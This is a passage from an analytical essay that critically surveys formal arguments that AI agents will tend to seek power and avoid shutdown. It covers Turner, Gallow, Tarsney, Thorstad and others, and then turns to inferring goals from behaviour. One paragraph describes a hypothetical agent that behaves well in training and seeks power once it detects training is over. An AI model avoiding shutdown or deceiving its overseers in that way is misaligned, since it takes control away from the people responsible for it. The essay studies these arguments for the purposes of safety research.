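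Suppose a developer trains an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II by rewarding the resources it holds at the end of a game, with a weight for each kind. If some weight is positive, Turner expects the agent to learn to gather that resource, which requires surviving. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and then has no reason to avoid losing. If they are all zero, training doesn't change its behaviour. We can therefore predict power-seeking only if we know something about which weights a developer might choose. Formally, the argument requires that whenever a plausible function favours the smaller set of outcomes, the relevant swaps also turn it into plausible functions.

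The agent must also be able to learn how to reach the outcomes that a new set of weights favours. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that weight the items a player holds at the end of Montezuma's Revenge. The learning algorithm DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, whatever the weights. A better algorithm could explore the next three rooms and find a sword. If it trains the agent to stay in the first room and take the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights makes the agent leave the room to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect in this way, and so to produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

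They also show that an agent needn't be optimal to have such a tendency. But Turner later warned against treating a reward function as a trained agent's goal, since it usually just determines how training changes the agent's network. The agent may end up with goals that no reward function described, or with nothing much like a goal, so counting reward functions isn't the same as counting the goals that training might produce. He still considers the mathematics correct but now thinks his result for observation histories has little practical relevance to AI safety.

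### What we learn from coherence

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences, while Turner's method counts utility functions. He connects the two by reassigning preferences in the same way. Let φ be a rule that replaces each outcome with another, never using the same replacement twice. For any lottery *L*, let φ(*L*) be the lottery we get by applying φ to each prize in *L*. The reassigned preferences rank *L* below *M* if and only if the original preferences rank φ(*L*) below φ(*M*).

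Suppose the original preferences are VNM-coherent and *u* represents them. If *L* gives outcome *o* with probability *p*(*o*), the expected utility of φ(*L*) is

Σ *p*(*o*)·*u*(φ(*o*)).

This is also the expected utility of *L* itself under the function *v*(*o*) = *u*(φ(*o*)), which has the same values as *u* but assigns them to different outcomes. So *v* represents the reassigned preferences, which are therefore coherent too. Each way of reassigning the preferences corresponds to a way of reassigning the utilities, and the arbitrary zero and unit make no difference. So if four fifths of an orbit of utility functions favour staying on, so do four fifths of the corresponding orbit of coherent preferences.

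Turner concludes that coherence can be evidence about what an agent will do, but only in some domains. Suppose we think the lamp machine is equally likely to choose its first move at random or to have coherent preferences over observation histories. Suppose also that, if it has such preferences, every reassignment of them is equally likely. The probability that it stays on is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and it rises to 0.8 if we learn that the machine's preferences are coherent. If its preferences are over action-observation histories instead, the probability is 0.5 both before and after we learn that they are coherent. These figures depend on treating every reassignment as equally likely, which is hard to justify for real machines.

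Even when preferences range over observation histories, the machine tends to stay on because it selects an outcome and knows how to reach it, not because it is coherent. A machine that picks one of the five possible observation histories at random and then brings it about has no stable preferences, but it still stays on with probability 4/5. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point about an agent that picks a final state at random, which survives in the Pac-Man example with probability 2/3. Such an agent differs from one that acts at random, just as driving competently to a random address differs from turning the steering wheel at random.

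## What "most utility functions" means

The lamp machine stays on with probability 4/5 only if each of the five observation histories is equally likely to have the highest utility. Turner's method doesn't supply that assumption, because it counts utility functions without assigning them probabilities. To predict what an agent with unknown goals will do, we therefore need a probability distribution over utility functions as well as a domain for them.

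### From counts to probabilities

Going right keeps Pac-Man alive and is optimal under four of the six utility functions in the example. But suppose a programmer wants to test the animation that plays when he dies, and will almost certainly enter 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. If that function has probability 0.9 and the other five have 0.02 each, Pac-Man goes right with probability 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, even though going right is still optimal under four of the six functions.

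Uneven weights don't always reverse the tendency. The counting argument matches each function that favours the less flexible action with *n* counterparts that favour the other one. If no function is more than *k* times as likely as any of its counterparts, the odds in favour of the more flexible action are at least *n* to *k*. For Pac-Man, *n* is 2, so a modest bias can cancel the tendency. In Turner's pixel world, *n* is 10^196, so only an enormous bias could cancel it, but a weighting that favours functions with short descriptions can be that uneven.

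Weighting the utility functions within each orbit equally is enough for a prediction only if most functions in every orbit favour the same action. If the favoured action differs between orbits, we also need to know how likely each orbit is.

### Gallow's randomly selected desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assigns probabilities directly to an agent's desires instead of counting. He is testing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superintelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals will probably protect themselves and their goals, improve their own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. Bostrom takes this as a reason to think that creating such an agent would, by default, end in catastrophe.

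Gallow first separates the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. People often confuse the two, but only the second predicts behaviour. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

His model has four steps.

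1. List the ways the world could turn out, and let *D*(*W*) measure how well world *W* satisfies the agent's desires.
2. Draw the values of *D* at random, subject to three conditions. Every world has the same expected value μ, a value is as likely to fall a given distance above μ as below it, and the values of some worlds carry no information about the values of others.
3. Specify a decision, including the probability *P*_A(*W*) of each world if the agent chooses act A.
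4. Assume that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*_A(*W*)·*D*(*W*), and work out how likely each act is to be that one.

Gallow includes the agent's chosen act in the description of each world, since a real agent may care about which act it chose. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π might not want to take a break from it to seize more computers. When worlds are described in this much detail, every act is uniquely best for infinitely many desires, as in Shah's construction.

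If there are only two acts, and their expected consequences differ in any way, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This is because any set of desires can be reflected around μ, so that a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The reflected desires are just as likely as the originals and reverse the agent's preference between the acts.

With three or more acts, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this for values of *D* that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of act A then has standard deviation

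σ × √(Σ *P*_A(*W*)²),

which is largest when A leads to one world for certain. Suppose one act does that and two others each lead to either of two worlds with equal probability. The standard deviations are σ for the first act and about 0.71σ for the others, and the chances of being best come to about 37%, 32% and 32%. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average, and averages are less often extreme. For the same reason, the certain act is also the most likely to be the worst.

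A second bias concerns later choices. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day the agent can take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. If the agent's desires are random, each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

The third bias is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it changes its desires, it gets "*a* with new desires". If it keeps them, it gets whichever it prefers of "*a* with old desires" and "*b* with old desires". When these three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half in this decision, and he expects the same in many others.

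Gallow finds a bias toward keeping options open in the prize game, even though his worlds record actions. For the lamp machine, staying on has no advantage when preferences range over action-observation histories. The results differ because taking a prize ends the game, while the lamp machine goes on pressing buttons after it switches off. If it couldn't press anything once it was off, there would be one history after switching off and four after staying on, and it would stay on with probability 4/5. So the prediction depends, oddly, on whether our model gives a switched-off machine any actions.

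### Survival and resources in Gallow's model

Gallow doesn't find a general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. An agent that enhances its own thinking may leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. Keeping a disruptive agent alive may also make the future less predictable than ending its life would.

An agent that wants more choices may still risk its survival. Suppose it can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it can play only once, an agent with random desires will prefer roulette half the time. If it faces the same choice again each time it survives, more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so it becomes more likely to play. It also isn't clear that eliminating humans would give an agent more choices, since other agents tend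 to force decisions on it.

He concludes that the biases offer at best weak support for Bostrom's fear. An act can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely. For the sake of argument, he grants that a superintelligent machine will have desires and that we should treat them as random, but he doubts both assumptions.

The condition that worlds have independent values is just as questionable. Two worlds with a million paperclips may differ only in the colour of a door. In Gallow's model, knowing the value of one doesn't help us predict the value of the other, so an agent that wants paperclips almost never occurs. Steel is useful to such an agent because it wants all the worlds that contain many paperclips. By making the values independent, Gallow removes the agents for which resources are most obviously useful, so his failure to find a bias toward resources is little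 evidence about agents with recognizable goals.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Christian Tarsney answers Gallow in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with weaker assumptions about the probabilities, which don't require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He assumes that reassigning a utility function's values among the outcomes never changes how likely the function is, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

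Tarsney then equates an agent's power in a situation with the lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One situation can give an agent more power than another in four ways.

| X gives more power than Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| every lottery available from Y is available from X, and so are some others | is more likely to choose X |
| every lottery available from Y is available from X, and so is every slight variation on it | chooses X with probability 1 |
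| the condition in the first row holds after we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| the condition in the second row holds after we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

The second row is the strongest result, and its proof is short. Moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves the best lottery available from Y. The improved lottery is available from X, so the agent prefers X. An agent might gain this kind of power by acquiring something useful for any purpose, such as money or computing power, and would accept some risk to get it.

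In the third row, the agent may be no more likely to choose X than Y. Suppose Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. From X the agent can choose either (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, Y's only lottery becomes one of the two available from X. But the agent prefers Y whenever it likes outcome 1 better than outcome 2, and it is equally likely to like outcome 2 better, so it chooses X half the time and Y half the time.

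Tarsney's results give some support to the items that Gallow rejects. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it can usually bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, as well as other outcomes. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can always ignore it.

These examples rely on coarse outcomes. If an outcome records whether the agent survived, then surviving and doing nothing produces a different outcome from dying. If outcomes record every choice, as Gallow's worlds do, two different choices never lead to the same outcome, so the first two rows of the table never apply. Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they start from different domains.

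Even with coarse outcomes, we often can't rank situations by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with probability 1/6.

| Agent's utilities | Best expected utility in the first situation | Best expected utility in the second |
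|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. Every utility function in an agent's orbit ranks the situation that offers more of the power that agent wants higher, so the two orbits favour different situations. Counting reassignments can't settle which orbit should get more weight. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose.

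The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative about an agent with a good chance of dominating everyone than about one that has to live among many rivals. For the second agent, seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life. Tarsney concedes that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are specified finely enough, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

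### Decision procedures that can be redirected

Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument works without this assumption. They consider any procedure that takes an input θ, which might be a utility function, a reward function or a number, and selects an outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to another set B if we can rearrange θ so that the procedure selects from B instead of A.

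More precisely, it is retargetable *n* times if, for each orbit of inputs, there are *n* rearrangements that meet three conditions:

1. each of them turns any input that favours A into one that favours B;
2. the new inputs are all ones that the procedure may receive;
3. no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same new input.

The counting argument then works as before, and in every orbit at least *n* times as many inputs favour B as favour A.

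The procedure can be quite stupid. Suppose Pac-Man receives a number from 1 to 6, goes left to his death if it is 1, and goes right otherwise. He survives for five of the six numbers. If he instead always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, he still survives under four of the six utility functions, because death has the lowest utility in only two. A procedure that picks death whatever its input isn't retargetable and doesn't produce this tendency to survive.

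A training process, which takes a reward function as input and outputs a trained agent, can be retargetable too. Turner and Tadepalli argue that people want training methods that can produce agents for many tasks, and that this usefulness is a sign of retargetability. They add that their results give no cause for concern if the agent shares our interests or if its procedure isn't retargetable.

This extension answers the objection that real machines don't maximize anything perfectly. But "most" now refers to most inputs, and developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them.

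### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that are consistent with the agent's training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from this set.

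They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down but can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards for unseen states don't affect whether a goal fits the training, so swapping them gives another goal that fits. The agent can get the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to certain other states repeatedly.

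For example, suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so staying in a room forever is worth ten times the room's reward for one step. If the reward is 12 for shutdown and 1 for the room, shutting down is better, by 12 to 10. If we swap the two rewards, staying in the room is better, by 120 to 1. If there are *n* such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals.

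This improves on counting all reward functions, because the developers' choices now matter. But the result also requires rewards that are never negative and an agent that cares enough about the distant future. Its weakest assumption is that training picks rewards for unseen states at random. If that were true, the CoinRun agent should have done something arbitrary when the coin moved. Instead it did what it had done before, which suggests that its goal tied the value of new states to the value of familiar ones. An agent trained to switch off when asked might likewise carry that habit into new situations.

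### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems of this kind don't support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He examines two in detail, the one by Turner and colleagues and an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares.

Thorstad first argues that the conclusion is too weak to establish a catastrophic risk. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To establish the risk, one has to show that agents will want power enough to accept the disempowerment of humanity to get it, and an agent that prefers to stay on may not want power that much.

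This objection succeeds against the theorems taken alone. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power partly answers it, since an agent might give up a great deal for such power. But how much it would give up depends on its utilities, and an agent that already expects a good outcome may not take the risk. Tarsney is right that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming, but we would need a justified weighting of goals to arrive at that figure.

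Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore what designers do. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent divides resources between regions of the universe and gives each region a weight. It strips a region of resources if it can use them better elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that humans live in one of these regions, but Thorstad points out that designers could give that region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. They answer that human preferences are complicated, so an agent that values our region highly might still rearrange it in ways we hate. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their theorems.

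His most ingenious objection is that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Most models represent shutdown as a single state, and the agent avoids it because so many other states are available. Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a huge network of states where the agent can move around forever without doing harm but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

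If one accepts this conclusion, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Alternatively, one could reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but notes that it requires giving up the practice of counting states without asking what the agent cares about.

A defender could count features instead of states, as Turner does when he reassigns the weights on shapes. Counting sheep would then be one feature, no matter how many states contained it, and Dreamland would lose its advantage. But the defender would have to justify the list of features, since the tendency to survive also disappears on some lists.

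Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat machines as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. He means models from reinforcement learning, in which the agent just adds up rewards for states. The objection is weaker against Tarsney, who allows any utility function over final outcomes, and against Turner and Tadepalli, who allow many other procedures.

A related objection uses a moral example. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we reassign the moral values of these four acts in every possible way, helping comes first in only a quarter of the cases. Nobody would conclude that a passer-by will probably harm her, because we know something about how people come to have their values. In reply to a similar worry, Tarsney says that an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it if we know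 nothing about an agent's preferences. But we do know that developers are trying to give AI systems certain preferences. We need to find out whether they succeed, and treating all reassignments as equally likely assumes that their efforts make no difference.

### Reward functions and goals

Turner thinks his results are correct but have little practical relevance, for a more basic reason than Thorstad's objections. If a reward function shapes a trained agent without becoming its goal, knowing exactly which reward functions developers use wouldn't be enough to work out the probabilities of the agents' goals.

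Retargetability avoids part of this problem because the reward function is only an input to training, which the agent may or may not adopt as its goal. We could in principle test whether a training method is retargetable by changing the rewards and observing what the trained agents do. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved.

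*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) bases its argument for power-seeking on how training works rather than on a count of goals. It describes an agent that has acquired broad goals its developers didn't intend and knows that they will penalize bad behaviour. The agent therefore behaves well during training, which earns it high reward and reinforces the goals behind its good behaviour. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly. If this is right, training could favour dangerous goals even if they were rare among all possible goals. But the argument needs evidence that training produces agents with such goals, and weighting utility functions can't provide it.

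## Giving more weight to simple utility functions

One way to weight utility functions unequally is to favour those with short descriptions. In an online discussion of Dutch books (sets of trades that guarantee someone a loss), a participant conceded that some utility function over the whole of time fits any behaviour, so knowing that an agent maximizes one doesn't tell us what to expect. The participant proposed adding a preference for simplicity. The claim about highly capable agents would then be that simple utility functions will usually explain their behaviour, not merely that their policies will be simple.

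Such a claim makes some behaviour very improbable but rules none out. Its empirical content is looser than that of a GARP test, but it is enough for a forecast.

### Description length as a prior

The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a utility function *U*, *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes *U*. A *simplicity prior* gives *U* the weight

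2^(−*K*(*U*)),

so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and we can rescale them into probabilities.

To learn from an agent's choices, we multiply each function's weight by the probability that someone maximizing it would have made those choices. We then forecast the next choice by averaging the functions' predictions using these updated weights.

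If several options are equally good, we assume that the agent picks one at random. This takes care of the constant utility function, which is about as short as a function can be and makes every choice optimal. It gives each of two options a probability of one half, and so gives any particular list of *n* choices a probability of only 2^(−*n*). In bits, the full cost of an explanation is

*K*(*U*) − log₂ *P*(choices | *U*),

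which is the length of the description plus whatever the description leaves unexplained. The explanation with the lowest total is the most probable.

### A thousand choices

Suppose a machine moves among 1,024 numbered cells. Each cell has two buttons, A and B, which send the machine to other cells, and we have a map of where every button leads. We put the machine in 1,000 different cells and record the first button it presses in each. There are 2^1000 possible records.

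Suppose the manufacturer chose the presses by tossing a coin and stored the results in the machine. As with the twitching robot, we can find a utility function that rewards exactly these presses, but a program for it has to contain the list. Fewer than one in a thousand such lists has a description shorter than 990 bits, so the program will almost certainly need about 1,000 bits. Writing down the presses themselves takes the same number, so the utility function doesn't give us a shorter description. It doesn't help us forecast the next press either, because after 999 presses, a function that rewards A next is about as long as one that rewards B next, and the forecast is still fifty-fifty.

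Now suppose the machine always presses the button that begins the shorter route to cell 37. Naming one cell out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. To predict the presses from this goal, we also need a planner, a program that searches the map for the shortest route. Suppose the planner is 500 bits long. If one button is better than the other in each of the 1,000 cells, these 510 bits predict every press.

| Explanation | Bits to describe it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
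|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is indifferent to everything | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| It wants to make exactly these presses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| It wants to reach cell 37 | 10, plus 500 for the planner | 0 | 510 |

The goal beats its rivals by 490 bits, which means odds of 2^490 to 1.

How much evidence we need depends on what we assume. If we already know that the machine is heading for some cell, the planner adds the same length to the explanation whichever cell it is. Each press rules out about half the remaining cells, so roughly ten presses are enough to identify cell 37. If we don't know that the machine is heading for a cell, we need more than 510 presses before the goal becomes a shorter explanation than a plain list of the presses.

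Once we have the goal, we can predict what the machine will press in the cells we didn't test, which we couldn't do from the list of old presses alone. We can even predict what it will do if someone rewires the buttons, provided that the machine has the new map.

### Short policies and short goals

If the machine pressed A all 1,000 times, the policy "always press A" describes the record in a few bits, and a utility function that gives a point for each press of A is hardly longer. This simple utility function makes the machine easy to predict, but the machine isn't goal-directed, because it would keep pressing A even if we rewired the buttons to change what A does. A simplicity prior can thus restore predictions without supporting the particular prediction that capable agents will pursue results.

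The example is an instance of something general. Given a program for any policy π, a short wrapper turns it into Shah's function, which rewards the agent for doing what π does. If the wrapper takes *a* bits,

*K*(*U*) ≤ *K*(π) + *a*.

In the other direction, a utility function and a planner together describe a policy. If the planner takes *b* bits and the map is known, then for any *U* from which the planner produces π,

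*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*U*) + *b*.

So the shortest utility function for a policy is at most a few bits longer than the policy, and shorter by at most the length of the planner. The proposal was that capable agents have simple utility functions, not merely simple policies. If we measure simplicity by length alone, a utility function can be simpler than its policy by at most the constant *b*.

### Agents and devices

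Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contrast into a test. They began with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a system either by its mechanics or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Mechanics explains a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo merely reacts to the board, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

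The test compares two families of descriptions. A *device* description gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* description gives a function that the system optimizes. Each family starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities on the observed behaviour. In the ideal version, each description within a family gets a weight of 2^(−length).

The experiments used simpler families. A triangle moved around a small grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10^14 possible rules. An agent could have one of only four goals, one for each balloon. Devices and agents could both make mistakes at an unknown rate. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so lower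 is better, and a gap of *d* means odds of *e*^*d* to 1.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then off to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
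| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

(For the path along the walls, the odds that Orseau and colleagues report are smaller than these scores imply, but on either reckoning they run to millions to one.)

The trip to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. A clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed because reaching such a remote place by chance would be unlikely. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, but this means little because both families describe the path worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6.

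The result in the fifth row depends on an extra assumption by Orseau and colleagues, that the agent can occasionally change its goal. When they held it to a single goal, its score was 92.1, and the device scored better.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of the four goals. The triangle by the wall might want to avoid walls, but the test left out this possibility because no balloon corresponds to it. If we added a goal for every possible list of moves, some agent would fit any path perfectly, and the results would then depend on how heavily the prior penalized contrived goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) restricts the goals further by naming a target in advance. If a mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, we assume that it optimizes some function of whether it gets the cheese, and we measure how well that assumption predicts its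 movements. This requires no prior over all utility functions, but someone has to think of cheese as a possible target.

The constant *b* limits the ideal version of the test. One of the devices is a program that combines a planner with a goal, so the device family can imitate any agent by adding the length of a planner, and the agent family's advantage can never exceed that length. Orseau and colleagues suggest a *speed prior*, which penalizes long computations as well as long programs, and so penalizes devices that plan. But agents' planning isn't penalized, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty for agents, with weights of 2^(−2·length). They offer this only as an example, and a different rate would change how some systems are classified.

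### Kosoy's measure

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy approaches the problem by asking how rarely a random simple policy would do as well as the agent. *PreDCA*, an account of her plan for an AI that learns its user's values, uses the quantity

*g* = −log₂ *P*(a random policy does at least as well by *U* as the agent does)

and gives each utility function a weight proportional to 2^(*g* − *K*(*U*)). A function gets a high weight if it is short and if the agent beats nearly every rival at maximizing it.

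The comparison depends a good deal on how we choose the rivals. The next table compares three of our machines, each with the utility function that rewards what it does. We assume that "press A" takes 5 bits.

| The machine | *K*(*U*) | *g* if all lists of presses are equally likely | *g* if simple policies are more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a list of coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
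| Always presses A | 5 | 1,000 | about 5 |
| Heads for cell 37 | 10 | 1,000 | about 510 |

If all lists are equally likely, the machine that always presses A has a margin of 995 bits, and the one that heads for cell 37 has 990. If simple policies are favoured, the machine that heads for cell 37 has a margin of roughly 500 bits. The margin for always pressing A falls to roughly 0 because a random short program will quite often do the same, and the margin for following the coin tosses is roughly 0 because the utility function is as long as the behaviour.

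Commenters on *PreDCA* noticed the same difficulty with people. If all sequences of actions are equally likely, the measure may assign you the utility function of acting exactly as your brain makes you act. That function is very long, but its length is fixed, while the probability that a random sequence matches your actions keeps shrinking as you act. Favouring simple policies removes the advantage, because the probability that a random policy matches yours is then roughly set by the length of a program for your brain.

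The machine that heads for cell 37 has a margin of 500 bits, the length of the planner. A later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research, raises a worry about this sort of score because programs that explicitly optimize something can be quite short. If someone wrote our planner in 50 bits, the margin would fall to 50, though the machine would be just as good at reaching cell 37. An earlier version of the measure also counted time and memory, which helps because the shortest search programs tend to be slow.

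Another comment on *PreDCA* concerns what the prior selects when two functions fit equally well. Suppose one function values happiness as certain chemical states of the brain, and another values the happiness that people would want if they understood more. An ordinary person's life probably scores about as well on either. The chemical function is presumably shorter, so it gets more weight, although it approves of keeping everyone's brain in a vat. (Nobody can compute *K* exactly in any case, and an AI that used the measure would have to keep improving its guesses.)

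### When the planner is unknown

Both measures assume that an agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what we could infer without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer knows the person's whole policy π and wants to recover *R* and *p*. A pair is compatible with the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π.

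By itself, this condition doesn't exclude any reward function, because some planner ignores its input and always produces π. This could have severe practical consequences. If a person's rewards are entirely unknown, then whatever an assistant does for them, it falls short of the best result under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The natural remedy is to prefer short pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the shortest include some absurd ones:

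- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1.

Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function gives π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of π and a small wrapper, so none can be much longer than π. All three are therefore within a constant of the length of the shortest compatible pair, in any language where these operations are short to write.

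Reversing both signs in a sensible pair also gives the same policy. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative, so that −*p* applied to −*R* gives π. A machine that plans well to reach cell 37 therefore behaves, on every possible map, exactly like one that plans as badly as possible to avoid it. The second description is only a few bits longer.

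We don't need to know which description is right to predict the presses, but we do need to know it to help the machine, or to tell whether a person's choices are serving her. The theorem also weakens the original proposal. If the planner can vary, the pairs that produce a policy π have a combined weight of about 2^(−*K*(π)), whatever reward functions they contain. We would then make the same forecasts by assuming a simple policy, so giving more weight to simple utility functions adds nothing to them.

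Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is much longer than the minimum. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of each such bias in each situation. It also has to specify what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that both between and within cultures. For instance, they disagree about what is rational in Allais's choices, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The policy doesn't contain these judgments, so each one makes the pair longer.

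This part of the argument is weaker for a machine that plans well. The sensible description of our cell-37 machine doesn't have to list any biases, and at 510 bits it may be as short as any other, though the absurd pairs are still almost as short.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't get rid of the absurd pairs. A planner that always produces π runs as fast as π does, so penalizing computing time doesn't exclude it. Limiting only the length of the reward function leaves the pair whose reward is always 0, and limiting only the length of the planner leaves the other two. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally long still allows a combination that uses one absurd pair in half the states and another in the rest.

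### Fixing the planner

The obvious reply is to hold the planner fixed by stipulating that our machine uses the route-finder. Wanting cell 37 then takes 10 bits to describe, and wanting to do exactly what a machine heading for cell 37 would do takes about 510, so the prior favours the first by about 2^500 to 1. Hating cell 37 doesn't fit the behaviour at all with that planner.

Orseau and colleagues in effect make this stipulation by assuming that agents optimize apart from random mistakes. Kosoy makes a similar one, because her measure gives no credit to a utility function that the agent maximizes poorly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's utility function. The disagreement is partly about what to call the stipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a *normative assumption*, one about what counts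 as rational or which rewards are likely, which no observation of behaviour could justify.

The choice of planner is a problem when the agent is human. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often and making mistakes at random. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and under a model that allows only random mistakes, a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Someone who forgets her umbrella every morning will appear to enjoy getting wet. The triangle that switched balloons was a smaller example of the same problem, since it looked like a device when modeled with a planner that couldn't switch.

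Yet people judge one another's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that humans share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and aren't learned by observation. If researchers could identify a small set of these assumptions, they might be able to work out the rest from data.

We could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting as if he had that hand. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably holds something weaker, or she may want to charm him by losing and have been convinced by his confidence that he will win. Here the two aims are opposites, and her call fits both. If we could read her program, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to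 win, or that it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when she is likely to lose. This works only if the variable labelled "cards" actually represents the cards.

### The choice of language

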